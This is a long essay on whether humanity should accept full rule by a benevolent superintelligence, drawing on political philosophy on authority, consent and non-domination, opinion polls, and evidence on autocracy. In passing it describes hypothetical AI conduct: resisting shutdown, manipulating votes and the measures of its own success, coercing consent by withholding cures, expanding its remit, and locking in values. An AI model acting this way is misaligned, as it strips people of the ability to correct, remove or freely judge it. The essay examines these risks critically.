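The guide has no authority over a local shepherd who knows the path better, and no say in whom the walkers marry. Raz later added that some decisions are better left to the person concerned, even if an authority would decide more accurately. On this view a superintelligence could earn authority over drug doses and flood defences without earning the final say over everything. Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts help only people who can reliably identify them and follow their directives. He thinks that in a society with many outlooks, people who have reason to obey experts will probably have reason to obey different ones. A devout Muslim and an atheist might trust the same AI on flood defences but not on schools.

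Raz's test also requires people to be able to tell whether obeying has helped. Some of the AI's record would be easy to judge. If infant deaths fell from 50 per thousand births to 5, families would notice even without reliable official figures. People would find it much harder to know what would have happened without the AI's rule. If cancer deaths halved in its first 20 years, an AI that only advised an elected government might have provided the same cures. The fair comparison is therefore with an elected government that has such an adviser, but once the AI ruled everywhere, there would be no such government to compare it with.

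Rost adds that the AI could shape the measures people judged it by. If they used surveys of life satisfaction, for example, it could raise the scores by lowering people's expectations. People would then have to work out whether the scores still reflected what they cared about, and the AI might understand that better than they did. Rost calls this a regress, because legitimacy requires independent evaluation, which requires good measures, and checking the measures requires abilities that only the AI has.

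Rost considers instrumentalism the strongest case for AI rule, but the regress weakens that case too. A strict instrumentalist could reply that good results would give the AI a right to rule even if no one could recognise them. That may be true, but it doesn't help the public decide whether to accept AI rule.

### Who could accept the offer for everyone

If people consented to the AI's rule, that would settle who appointed it, but the AI would also rule everyone who refused. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss whether experts should choose the values of AI systems. They think the objection that this might coerce people illegitimately is more promising than the objection that it gives experts illegitimate authority. Full rule by an AI would certainly coerce people, since even those who voted against it would have to obey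 its laws.

A rule of unanimity would protect her, but it would make acceptance practically impossible. Even if each of 8 billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the probability that everyone accepted would be about e⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000. Estlund also thinks that giving every individual a veto gives unreasonable people too much power and favours the status quo even when it is unjust.

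A simple majority would be easier to reach, but everyone in Europe and the Americas could vote no and still lose. The losers of an ordinary election put up with the result largely because they can try again in a few years. After an irreversible handover, neither the losers nor people born later would have that chance.

Governments could agree to AI rule on their citizens' behalf, as they do with treaties. But many governments have no electoral mandate, and voters give the others power for only a few years. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature can't transfer its lawmaking power, because the people authorized it to make laws, not to appoint other lawmakers. Some legal theorists base a state's authority on its duty to act for its people, much as a guardian acts for a child who never chose one. Rost finds that this theory leaves the most room for a limited governing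 role for AI, but it requires that people be able to revoke the arrangement, which they couldn't do under full AI rule.

Companies also couldn't infer consent to an AI's rule from the number of people who use it, because someone can let an AI book a dentist's appointment without agreeing to let it run the country. Locke thought people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, but Estlund points out that they could then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of asking for their consent.

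The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a blanket ban, which even he finds somewhat excessive. He criticises Bostrom for writing about when to build superintelligence without mentioning consent. Häggström is writing about building it, but the case for consent is at least as strong when people would also have to obey it. He doesn't say how large a solid majority is, and even if two-thirds of the world consented, more than 2.7 billion people would live under a ruler they hadn't accepted.

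Informed consent is also hard to obtain. Before surgery, a patient hears the risks and the alternatives, but nobody could give voters a reliable figure for the risk that the AI is deceiving them. Consent also doesn't count if it is given under duress, as when someone agrees to lend a car because the borrower has threatened to kill them. An AI that had already found a cure for childhood leukaemia, and withheld it until the public voted yes, would be putting the parents of sick children under similar duress.

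### Consent that the AI produces itself

A superintelligence could probably reach any voting threshold if people let it campaign. In 1804, French voters officially approved making Napoleon emperor by about 3.5 million votes to 2,600, but historians don't treat that as a fair measure of French opinion. A landslide for an AI would be harder to dismiss, because every ballot might be genuine.

Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument has consented properly, even if the argument came from the AI. To estimate how much difference the AI itself made, officials could randomly assign some people to discuss the offer with it before the vote and others to read a leaflet, written by people, that makes the same arguments. If 80 per cent of those who talked to the AI accepted but only 40 per cent of the leaflet readers did, the conversations would account for the gap. This wouldn't prove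 manipulation, because the AI might simply have answered questions well, but it would be a good reason to delay the vote and study the conversations.

People might defer to the AI even if it never tried to persuade them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that people normally authorise a ruler conditionally and as relative equals. If they believe the ruler is superintelligent, nobody feels qualified to resist its judgment, and their consent becomes blind deference. Approval ratings after a handover would therefore be poor evidence that people had freely accepted the AI's rule. Surveys taken before any superintelligence exists are better evidence in this respect, though respondents have to imagine what they are judging.

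### What people say now

The polling firm Blue Rose Research ran the survey closest to the offer. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports that the firm asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies would count as a success. Fifty-nine per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Sixty-five per cent rejected a world without work, while 20 per cent welcomed it.

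The poll also asked about living like pets, the fate that Minsky thought people might get if they were lucky. According to *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a newsletter written as an interview with Claude, two-thirds of people rejected a life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control. The newsletter credits the result to Blue Rose by way of Teslo's essay. Few people like being compared to a dog, so the plainer question about a world run by AI is probably a better guide to what they think of the offer.

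Some of those who said no may have doubted that the AI would be kind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73 per cent of its respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That worry is hard to set aside when answering a question about a benevolent superintelligence.

Wording affects the answers too. Blue Rose found that 58 per cent would push a button to stop AI from advancing. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 American adults in September, found that people would rather slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Someone who wants a slowdown might still press a stop button if the only alternative is to carry on. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer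 when they can. In Pew's survey, 37 per cent chose the middle answer, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

Opinion on superintelligence itself is also mostly negative. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building it. In Britain, ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) found 73 per cent in favour of halting its quick development, though ControlAI campaigns for restrictions. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) covers a June survey of 2,585 people in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control. The alternative was legal rights for AI, so some of them may have been rejecting those rights rather than AI rule.

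Opinion on the pace of development is closer to evenly divided outside the United States. In September, Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of six countries: the US, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Between 45 and 51 per cent wanted to pause work on more powerful AI, and between 31 and 40 per cent wanted to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American figures as 48 per cent for a pause and 31 per cent for continuing, with 22 per cent unsure. These surveys leave out most of the world's population, including everyone in India, China and Nigeria, so they can't show whether Häggström's solid majority exists.

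An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos suggests how people might give up control without wanting to. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, and 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Yet 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. People who think AI is good for them but bad for society could keep handing it small decisions while opposing the society that results.

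Polls measure whether people would accept a ruler as rightful, not whether it would be rightful. Abiri warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis if people didn't recognise its authority. An AI that took power now would have to force or persuade many unwilling people. If opposition fell from 59 to 10 per cent in the month after a superintelligence began campaigning, people would have good reason to investigate how it had changed so many minds.

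## Whether people ruled by a kind AI would be free

Even a legitimate ruler could leave people less free than before. Whether a kind AI would do so depends on whether freedom requires only that nobody stops people from doing what they choose, or also that nobody has the power to stop them.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, gave the best-known modern version of the first view, freedom as non-interference. He compared a choice to a set of doors, and held that a person is free when other people have left all of them open, including those the person doesn't want to use. If only the preferred door counted, a prisoner could become free by learning to love his cell, and a persuasive enough AI could free a whole country by convincing people to want only what it allowed. By Berlin's standard, an AI that left people alone would leave them free.

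In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture. Every door is open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, so people get through only because he lets them. Pettit makes the same point with a horse in *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*. A horse on slack reins wanders where it likes, but its rider can pull on them at any moment. "Free rein is not freedom," Pettit writes. On this second view, freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has such power over you. Its defenders call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic, where a slave was unfree even if his master was gentle.

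Pettit's human example is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law lets her husband, Torvald, decide whether she may leave the house, whom she sees and which church she attends. As Pettit tells it, Torvald adores her and lets her do as she pleases. She is free by Berlin's standard but not by Pettit's, because everything she does depends on Torvald's continuing goodwill. This is true even if he wishes he didn't have the power.

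### Three conditions and two tests

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines domination by three conditions. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can (1) interfere, (2) on an arbitrary basis, (3) in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Sparrow (2023) applies these conditions to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*.

Someone can interfere with a choice without using force, by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misdescribing it. An AI that misled people about a job abroad would be interfering, as would one that cancelled their passports. A decision is "arbitrary", in the technical sense used here, if nothing forces the decision-maker to respect the interests of the people affected as those people see them, so even a wise and well-reasoned decision can be arbitrary. The choices that matter most are basic liberties such as speaking,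 worshipping, moving house and changing jobs.

Pettit's "eyeball test" for this kind of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Since the test depends on the reasons people have, whatever they feel, a timid man passes it if his rights are secure. A nation could adore its AI ruler and still fail.

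Laws also interfere with people, but Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating anyone, as long as citizens share control over them as equals. His test is whether people who lose out from a decision can see it as tough luck. If the state builds a prison behind someone's garden, that person should have good reason to think the state would have chosen the site even if no official had disliked them.

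### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's case against even a friendly superintelligence goes roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free, and being free requires that nothing dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will, whether or not it wants to.
3. A superintelligence could interfere at will, because it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
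4. Making it friendly changes what it wants to do and leaves what it can do as it was.
5. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence, however well it treated them.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Sparrow thinks the ultimate check on any government is that its citizens could overthrow it, and he takes from Bostrom and others the view that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. This is easy to believe under the offer, since the AI would run the networks that any rebels used. Sparrow says people would then have reason to please the AI, as cats and dogs please whoever feeds them. A novelist who had written a satire about the AI might decide not to publish it, even if the AI had never punished anyone for a joke.

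One objection is that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service working for a parliament. Sparrow agrees that AI can be useful in this way, but thinks consultation is only half of what freedom requires. Power must be "hostage to reason", which means that the ruler has to listen to the people and stop if they aren't convinced. An AI that polled everyone each morning would be listening, but it could still decide for itself whether to stop.

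Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, argues that to avoid domination by their government, citizens must take away three of its powers: to keep them inside its borders, to treat like cases differently, and to choose the laws regardless of what they think. An AI that ruled everywhere would have the first power automatically, because people would have nowhere to emigrate to. It could promise not to use the other two, but nobody could hold it to the promise. Citizens hold a government to its promises through courts, elections and protest, but Rost doubts that this would work with an AI. If a badly designed institution dominates people, they can redesign it, but if the domination comes from the gap in ability between them and the AI, a new constitution would not close that gap. By contrast, legislators tolerate independent central banks partly because they can change a bank's mandate,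 and sometimes do.

The other objection is that engineers could build the AI so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He replies that such an AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain at its mercy. They would be free only if the AI could not act against them, presumably because its design made the wish impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and he wonders whether a being with fixed desires would be a real agent. He also points out that fixing the AI's motives would make any mistake in them permanent.

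The doubt about agency is weak, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. The point about mistakes is much stronger. An AI that could never stop equating welfare with happiness would keep moving widows like Margaret out of their houses, even though it meant well.

### God, and an atrocity

The example of the child comes from *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), whose main reply to Sparrow is to put God in the AI's place. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, meaning that nothing irrational influences him. Swinburne argues that such a being would also be perfectly good, since he would know which action was best and nothing would divert him from it. This God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the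 eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that no such God exists. Luck thinks that anyone who would welcome a good God, believer or not, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Some people would keep the premises. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. For everyone else, the parallel counts against Sparrow's argument, but it supports the case for AI rule less than it seems to. Swinburne's God is good by definition, while the AI's goodness would depend on its training, and passing tests would establish it only slowly. A person can consistently welcome a ruler who couldn't be bad and refuse one who merely seems good. Luck wouldn't necessarily disagree, since he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He claims only that if it were, the lost freedom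 wouldn't make its existence bad.

Luck's other argument compares two futures. In both, an AI helps people create technologies that transform them, and despite its efforts they grow decadent and afraid of losing their luxuries. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attacks. Although the second AI dominates humanity, Luck thinks it is plainly the better one to have.

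It is hard to disagree, especially for republicans, because the aliens' freedom counts too. Like Bostrom's imagined homemade nuclear bombs, the example supports only a power to prevent atrocities. But an AI able to stop all of humanity would have to be stronger than all of humanity, and only its own restraint would keep it from using that power for anything else. This makes the choice harder than either future suggests.

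Luck concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximum freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for an agent that would interfere only when interference was right. Preventing a harm doesn't always make interference right. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning the child with a cigarette. He expects a superintelligence to see more clearly which harms justify interference. Perhaps it would, but it would also be the one deciding when to interfere, which is arbitrary power by Pettit's definition.

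Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, reply that Luck's position is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works and even more so if they don't. There is a good case for both claims. If people understood the AI, whoever understood it best might be able to adjust what it counted as a good reason to interfere, and everyone else would be at the mercy of those people as well as the AI. If nobody understood it, nobody could tell whether its interference was rightful.

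### Parents, children and adults

Luck uses parents as an example of how domination can be acceptable. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that a society could stop parents from dominating their children only by giving up things that matter more, including good care and the closeness of family life. She thinks parents should still raise children under the least dominating arrangement that provides those goods.

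Luck concedes that children's limited abilities make them vulnerable in ways that adults are not. Pettit, too, reserves the status of a free person for adults of sound mind. Luck mentions the argument that everyone is a child next to a superintelligence, but declines to make it.

He is right to decline it. People let adults run their own lives because adults can manage well enough, even when others are cleverer. A plumber doesn't lose the right to choose his own holidays when a Nobel laureate moves in next door. If the gap in ability were what counted, he would lose that right, and so would the laureate when someone cleverer moved in.

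Parental power also has limits that the AI's would lack. A court can remove a child from a cruel home. Good parents try to make themselves unnecessary and have usually succeeded by the time their children are 18, whereas an AI that kept improving would get further ahead of the people in its care. The comparison with parents works better when the AI only protects people from particular weaknesses. Adults addicted to gambling sometimes ask a casino to turn them away, and an AI could do the same for many kinds of temptation. But these adults choose the restriction themselves, and it lasts for a fixed period.

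### A power that nobody will use

Sparrow's argument seems least convincing when the AI is almost certain never to abuse its power. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose criticism Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, complains that republicans worry about what might have happened instead of what actually happens.

Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. A stranger might one day buy the company you work for and become your boss, while your present boss can sack you this afternoon. Only your present boss has power over you now, and Pettit thinks that power is a fact about the actual world. It gives you two grounds for concern. One is that your boss might use the power, which matters less as it becomes less likely. The other is that your boss has it at all, which matters just as much however unlikely its use is.

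A variation on Nora's case separates safety from freedom. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that Torvald will lock Nora in. Her neighbour Ingrid has full legal rights but a worse husband, and the chance that he will lock her in illegally is 1 per cent a year. Over 40 years that comes to about 4 per cent for Nora and 33 per cent for Ingrid, so Nora is much safer. But Ingrid can call the police, and she can insist on things that Nora has to ask for. Many people would choose Nora's marriage, and they could do so without believing that she was freer than Ingrid. Everyone ruled by a truly kind AI would be in Nora's position.

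Pettit's 2024 chapter also suggests that Sparrow overstates the case when he calls people under a friendly AI slaves. In the chapter's account, domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how much the powerful agent likes to intrude. An AI that hated meddling would therefore dominate people less than one that enjoyed it, though no citizen could check the power of either.

Kolodny thinks instead that the evil in Nora's marriage is subordination, or being set beneath another person as an inferior. As Pettit reads him, an entirely well-disposed husband could remove that evil without any change in the law. Kolodny also holds that only an individual, natural person can be anyone's superior in this sense. On a strict reading, then, nobody would be subordinate to an AI, though they might be to the people who had built it. This view has some force, since a machine's decision may sting less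 than a neighbour's, but it does little to help someone whom the machine has refused a flat.

Others defend non-interference directly. According to *Freedom and Actual Interference*, a law that interferes with some actions can still protect people from greater interference overall, so Pettit's theory isn't the only one that can explain how laws make people freer. If so, an AI that imposed a few mild rules and prevented every kidnapping might make people freer than any government has. Pettit accepts that both ideas count as freedom and would choose between them by the sort of society each would lead to. That test favours his own idea in the case of the offer, because someone who cares only about interference has no complaint about a ruler's power until the ruler uses it, and under full rule it would then be too late to complain.

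### Whether losing control is bad in itself

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates domination from two other ways to lose power to an AI. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life by finding food, friends and something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. A kind AI needn't incapacitate anyone, and might do the reverse by curing diseases, but it would disenfranchise everyone. For Bales, it would dominate people only if its power was illegitimate. He gives the example of a good basketball coach, who decides how the players train and where they play but has their consent and doesn't disempower them, though players can also leave the team.

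Bales mostly leaves open whether these losses are bad, but he notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democratic public's. This distinction is a fair warning against assuming that human control is good no matter who has it. Billions of people live under governments they can't vote out, and an AI that replaced one of those governments wouldn't take away any control they had.

He also describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would flourish but have a say in almost nothing that happened. Bales thinks this might be just if those AIs had moral status and far outnumbered people. But it wouldn't follow that people should want to bring this about, which is a useful answer to anyone who defends a handover by pointing to the digital minds it would create.

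Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines towards independence from the United States, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. His reason was that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own, which is an argument about the results of self-rule, not its value in itself. People can test whether they value self-rule for its own sake by imagining an AI that would always pass exactly the laws they would have passed. Those who would still feel they had lost something do value it for its own sake, while anyone else who objects to AI rule is objecting out of fear that it would go wrong.

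### A limit or a cost

Someone deciding on the offer has to settle whether freedom is a limit that no benefit can override or whether losing it is a loss to weigh against the benefits. Republican philosophers lean towards treating it as a limit. Freedom as non-domination is their paramount political value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Pettit thinks it can guide a just state by itself, though he accepts that other values exist. Luck weighs the freedom lost against the harm prevented. Sparrow talks of slavery and says the benefits would have to be spectacular, but he allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they see the prospect as a threat and not a promise.

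If freedom is treated as a limit that benefits can't override, the decision is simple. People should refuse full rule by an AI, even one proven to be benevolent. This would sometimes have terrible results, since they would have to refuse even if the AI would save millions of children whom no other arrangement could save. Anyone who takes this view should also object to other unchecked power, such as an employer's power to sack people at will or a technology company's power over those who depend on its products. They can still accept an AI that people are able to overrule in practice. The limit gives less guidance to people who already live under a dictator, since they would have an unchecked ruler either way.

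Weighing a loss of freedom against an AI's benefits requires judging how much the loss matters, and people disagree about that. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, as saying in 2015 that "we want to be the family pet". Most Americans rejected that kind of life when pollsters described it to them. A dying patient might give up far more freedom for a cure than a healthy journalist would, though both would live under the same AI. Whatever weight people give to the loss, it should increase with the number of choices the AI could affect and the difficulty of taking back its power.

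The two views also differ on small grants of power to the AI. Someone who weighs lost freedom against benefits could approve a hundred grants, each worth its small loss of freedom, and then find that nobody could overrule the AI. A person who treats freedom as a limit would refuse the grant that removed the public's last effective check, but only if they recognised which grant that was.

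## What happens when it errs and cannot be removed

An effective check on the AI would matter most when it made a serious mistake. Suppose it closes every school and gives each child a private tutor, run by one of its own copies. Exam results rise and parents are pleased. Twenty years later, the first of these children are adults who find it hard to work in a group or accept losing an argument. Under an elected government, somebody would campaign to reopen the schools and might win, but if the AI rules with full power, the schools reopen only if it agrees that closing them was a mistake.

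Voters already leave some decisions to experts whose work they can't easily judge, and they have ways of catching the experts' mistakes. Rost asks whether those would work on a superintelligence. He sets six conditions for giving an AI a role in government, and thinks a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate.

### Central bankers, a Roman farmer and a superintelligence

One of the six conditions is accountability, which means that an institution has to show what it is doing, answer for it, and face consequences if it does badly. Central banks meet this condition fairly well. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election even if that causes inflation afterwards, so many countries let an independent bank set the rates. The bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, legislators question its governor, and politicians choose the next one. Each check can work when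 another fails. If inflation is 9 per cent when the target was 2, anyone can see it, and the governor can still lose her job even if she has explained her decisions badly.

Another condition is that people can correct the ruler or shut it down. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an extreme emergency. He had full authority, but for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered politically for staying. The system had broken down by 44 BC, when Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The senators who wanted to remove him had to kill him, and nobody could do that to an AI with copies in a hundred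 data centres.

The remaining conditions are legitimacy, non-domination, limited scope and resilience, which means that society can carry on if the ruler fails.

| Condition | What goes wrong with a superintelligence | What Rost thinks might help |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Non-domination | Its greater ability gives it power that citizens can't control | New political theory |
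| Limited scope | It does most things better than other bodies, so its remit keeps growing | Better design |
| Resilience | Too much depends on one system | Better design |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its answers | Technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | It could resist | Technical progress, though he calls this contested |

Rost describes the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, limited scope and resilience as structural. They come from the gap in ability between the AI and everyone else, so they would persist even if the AI were built differently. He is judging an AI with a limited mandate that at least tries to do its job. An AI with full rule would do worse, since its scope would have no limits.

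Limits on an AI's scope tend to erode even if everyone acts in good faith. An AI that manages flood defences well might persuade a parliament to let it handle planning permission. During a pandemic it might exceed its powers, and if it saved lives, few people would want to punish it. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague, because where people build affects where water goes, and both affect house prices. Each extension could be sensible and democratic, but together they could leave elected bodies with almost nothing to decide.

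Rost thinks that written boundaries, enforced by an independent reviewer, could slow this down. His example from the European Union suggests how much such boundaries depend on politics. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law should be left to national governments and parliaments. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to take collective action, such as strikes, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, and it did not concede that the parliaments were right. If the governments had wanted the law, the Commission could have gone ahead.

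Rost suggests using several AIs that check one another for resilience. This would help if one broke down, but less if they all shared the same mistake.

Accountability and correction might become easier as researchers get better at examining AI systems. But a superintelligence would, by definition, be clever enough to resist shutdown, so it would accept shutdown only if it wanted to or if it had a design that it couldn't get around. The first would mean that someone had already solved alignment, and nobody has demonstrated the second at that level of ability.

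The most worrying part of Rost's argument is that the checks would fail together. Citizens can accept a ruler's reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions only if they can evaluate what it does. Suppose three oversight bodies each miss one serious error in five. If they work independently, all three miss the same error 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the AI to explain its decisions, and its explanation misleads either all of them or none, all three miss the error 20 per cent of the time, although the public would still see three separate bodies.

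One could object that Rost takes his conditions from democratic theory, so an AI ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the accountability condition. This shows that the test isn't biased against every unelected expert, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only good results matter. That person needs to know how often the AI would err and how long its errors would last.

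### How a mistake becomes permanent

People have to notice an error before they can fix it. If the AI had closed schools everywhere, they would have no country with schools to compare with their own. They would have only old people's memories of school, which they might dismiss because old people have always complained about the young.

People might notice the error and still be unable to reverse it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how AI could make a set of values last indefinitely, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A government that wanted to preserve a constitution forever would train an AGI to understand it and to treat enforcing it as a goal. It would then put the AGI in charge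 of the police and army, or make their robots obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places in case someone destroyed one. As the working versions learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they hadn't drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. But their Constitution required that people who escaped slavery be returned to their owners. Americans could amend it, and they abolished slavery in 1865, though only after a civil war. If the ghosts had faithfully enforced the original text with an invincible army, and no one could amend it, people who escaped would still be returned to slavery today.

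Bad regimes have often ended because the ruler died, the next generation thought differently, or a foreign power intervened. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all three causes. An AI doesn't age, and a single world power has no foreign rivals. A ruler able to design new minds, or to choose the preferences of people's children, could have a population that sincerely approved of its rule, and MacAskill adds that a dictator in that position wouldn't need surveillance.

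This kind of permanence can develop over time. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only 10 years, but uses them to secure the next 20, and those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This possibility is a good reason to be careful about accepting the offer for a trial period. If the AI could use a ten-year trial to make its removal impractical, the public would have agreed to permanent rule without knowing it.

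The third problem is that people could forget how to govern. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this might happen without an offer, a takeover or even a sudden advance in AI. They argue that governments and economies serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, which gives them a reason to serve people even where nobody votes.

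The pressure on rulers to keep people's cooperation is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need human staff for their secret police. States that live on oil revenue feel less of this pressure. They depend less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so ordinary people have less influence over them. If AI did most of the work, people in every state could lose influence in a similar way.

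Obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income, nobody is poor, but citizens depend entirely on a government that no longer needs anything from them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they suggest measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions.

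Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They mostly don't work or fight, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote in large numbers. But their votes count because officials act on the result. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair challenge to them as forecasts, but it matters less for judging the offer, which assumes that a superintelligence already exists.

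If an AI ruled fully, people would lose deliberate control of society at once, and their ability to run it would decay over time. If the AI stepped down after 50 years, anyone who had been running a hospital at 35 when it took over would be 85. A considerate AI could prevent some of this decay by keeping people in practice, as airlines do by having pilots land by hand. But it would have to let people make real decisions and accept that some would be worse than its own.

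### What the record of human autocrats shows

Economists can't study AI rulers, but they have compared countries where people can remove their government with countries where they can't. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) examined 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. They estimate that 25 years after a country becomes democratic, its GDP per person is about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, or roughly an extra 0.7 per cent a year.

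Countries tend to become democratic after an economic slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit democracy with the ordinary recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore allowed for each country's recent GDP and for lasting differences between countries. They also tried a method that makes fewer assumptions about how GDP moves, which put the GDP gain at 20 to 25 per cent, and another based on waves of democratisation spreading through a region, which put it at about 25 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, though none of the methods is as good as an experiment. Their measure of democracy includes free elections, limits on leaders and some civil rights, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of being able to dismiss a ruler.

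Economic results vary much more under autocracy than under democracy, and that variation matters more here than the average result. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* finds this pattern in data on more than 180 states and territories going back to 1789. Economists call it the autocratic gamble. South Korea and Singapore grew very fast under autocratic governments, while Zaire grew poorer under Mobutu Sese Seko.

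Growth also seems to depend on the type of autocracy. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates regimes where one person or a small elite holds power from those where a party or other institution limits the leader. From 1961 to 2010, average growth was 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutional autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Over 50 years, an economy would roughly triple at 2.31 per cent but only double at 1.37 per cent.

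These are raw averages, and the gap is less certain when the researchers control for other differences. Autocracies did significantly worse than democracies under five of eight common ways of classifying regimes. Personalist regimes did significantly worse than institutional ones in three of seven comparisons. Blattman and colleagues cautiously conclude that if autocracy does slow growth, the damage is concentrated where one person or a small group rules.

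In the model in *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007), an autocracy governs well when the group that keeps the leader in power is willing to remove a bad one. The group will be willing only if it expects to stay in power without him. Mexico's long-ruling party, the PRI, for example, replaced its president every six years and stayed in power. Under full rule by an AI, no group could remove the ruler.

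Being unable to remove a ruler may also make disasters worse. Imam and Temple (2023), in *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, found that severe economic collapses are more persistent under autocracy. In a version of the paper covering 123 developing countries from 1971 to 2016, they say instead that such collapses are more likely to deepen. Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2016), in *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, found that party-run autocracies did better than democracies when growth was speeding up but no better at limiting the size of falls.

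All of this evidence comes from human rulers, many of them selfish, so defenders of AI rule can say that a benevolent AI would be among the rulers who govern well. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) tested whether benevolence explains why some autocrats govern well. It scored governments in more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019 on long-term benevolence, using measures such as the priority they gave to health and education. If some autocrats were unusually benevolent, autocracies should have had some of the best scores as well as some of the worst.

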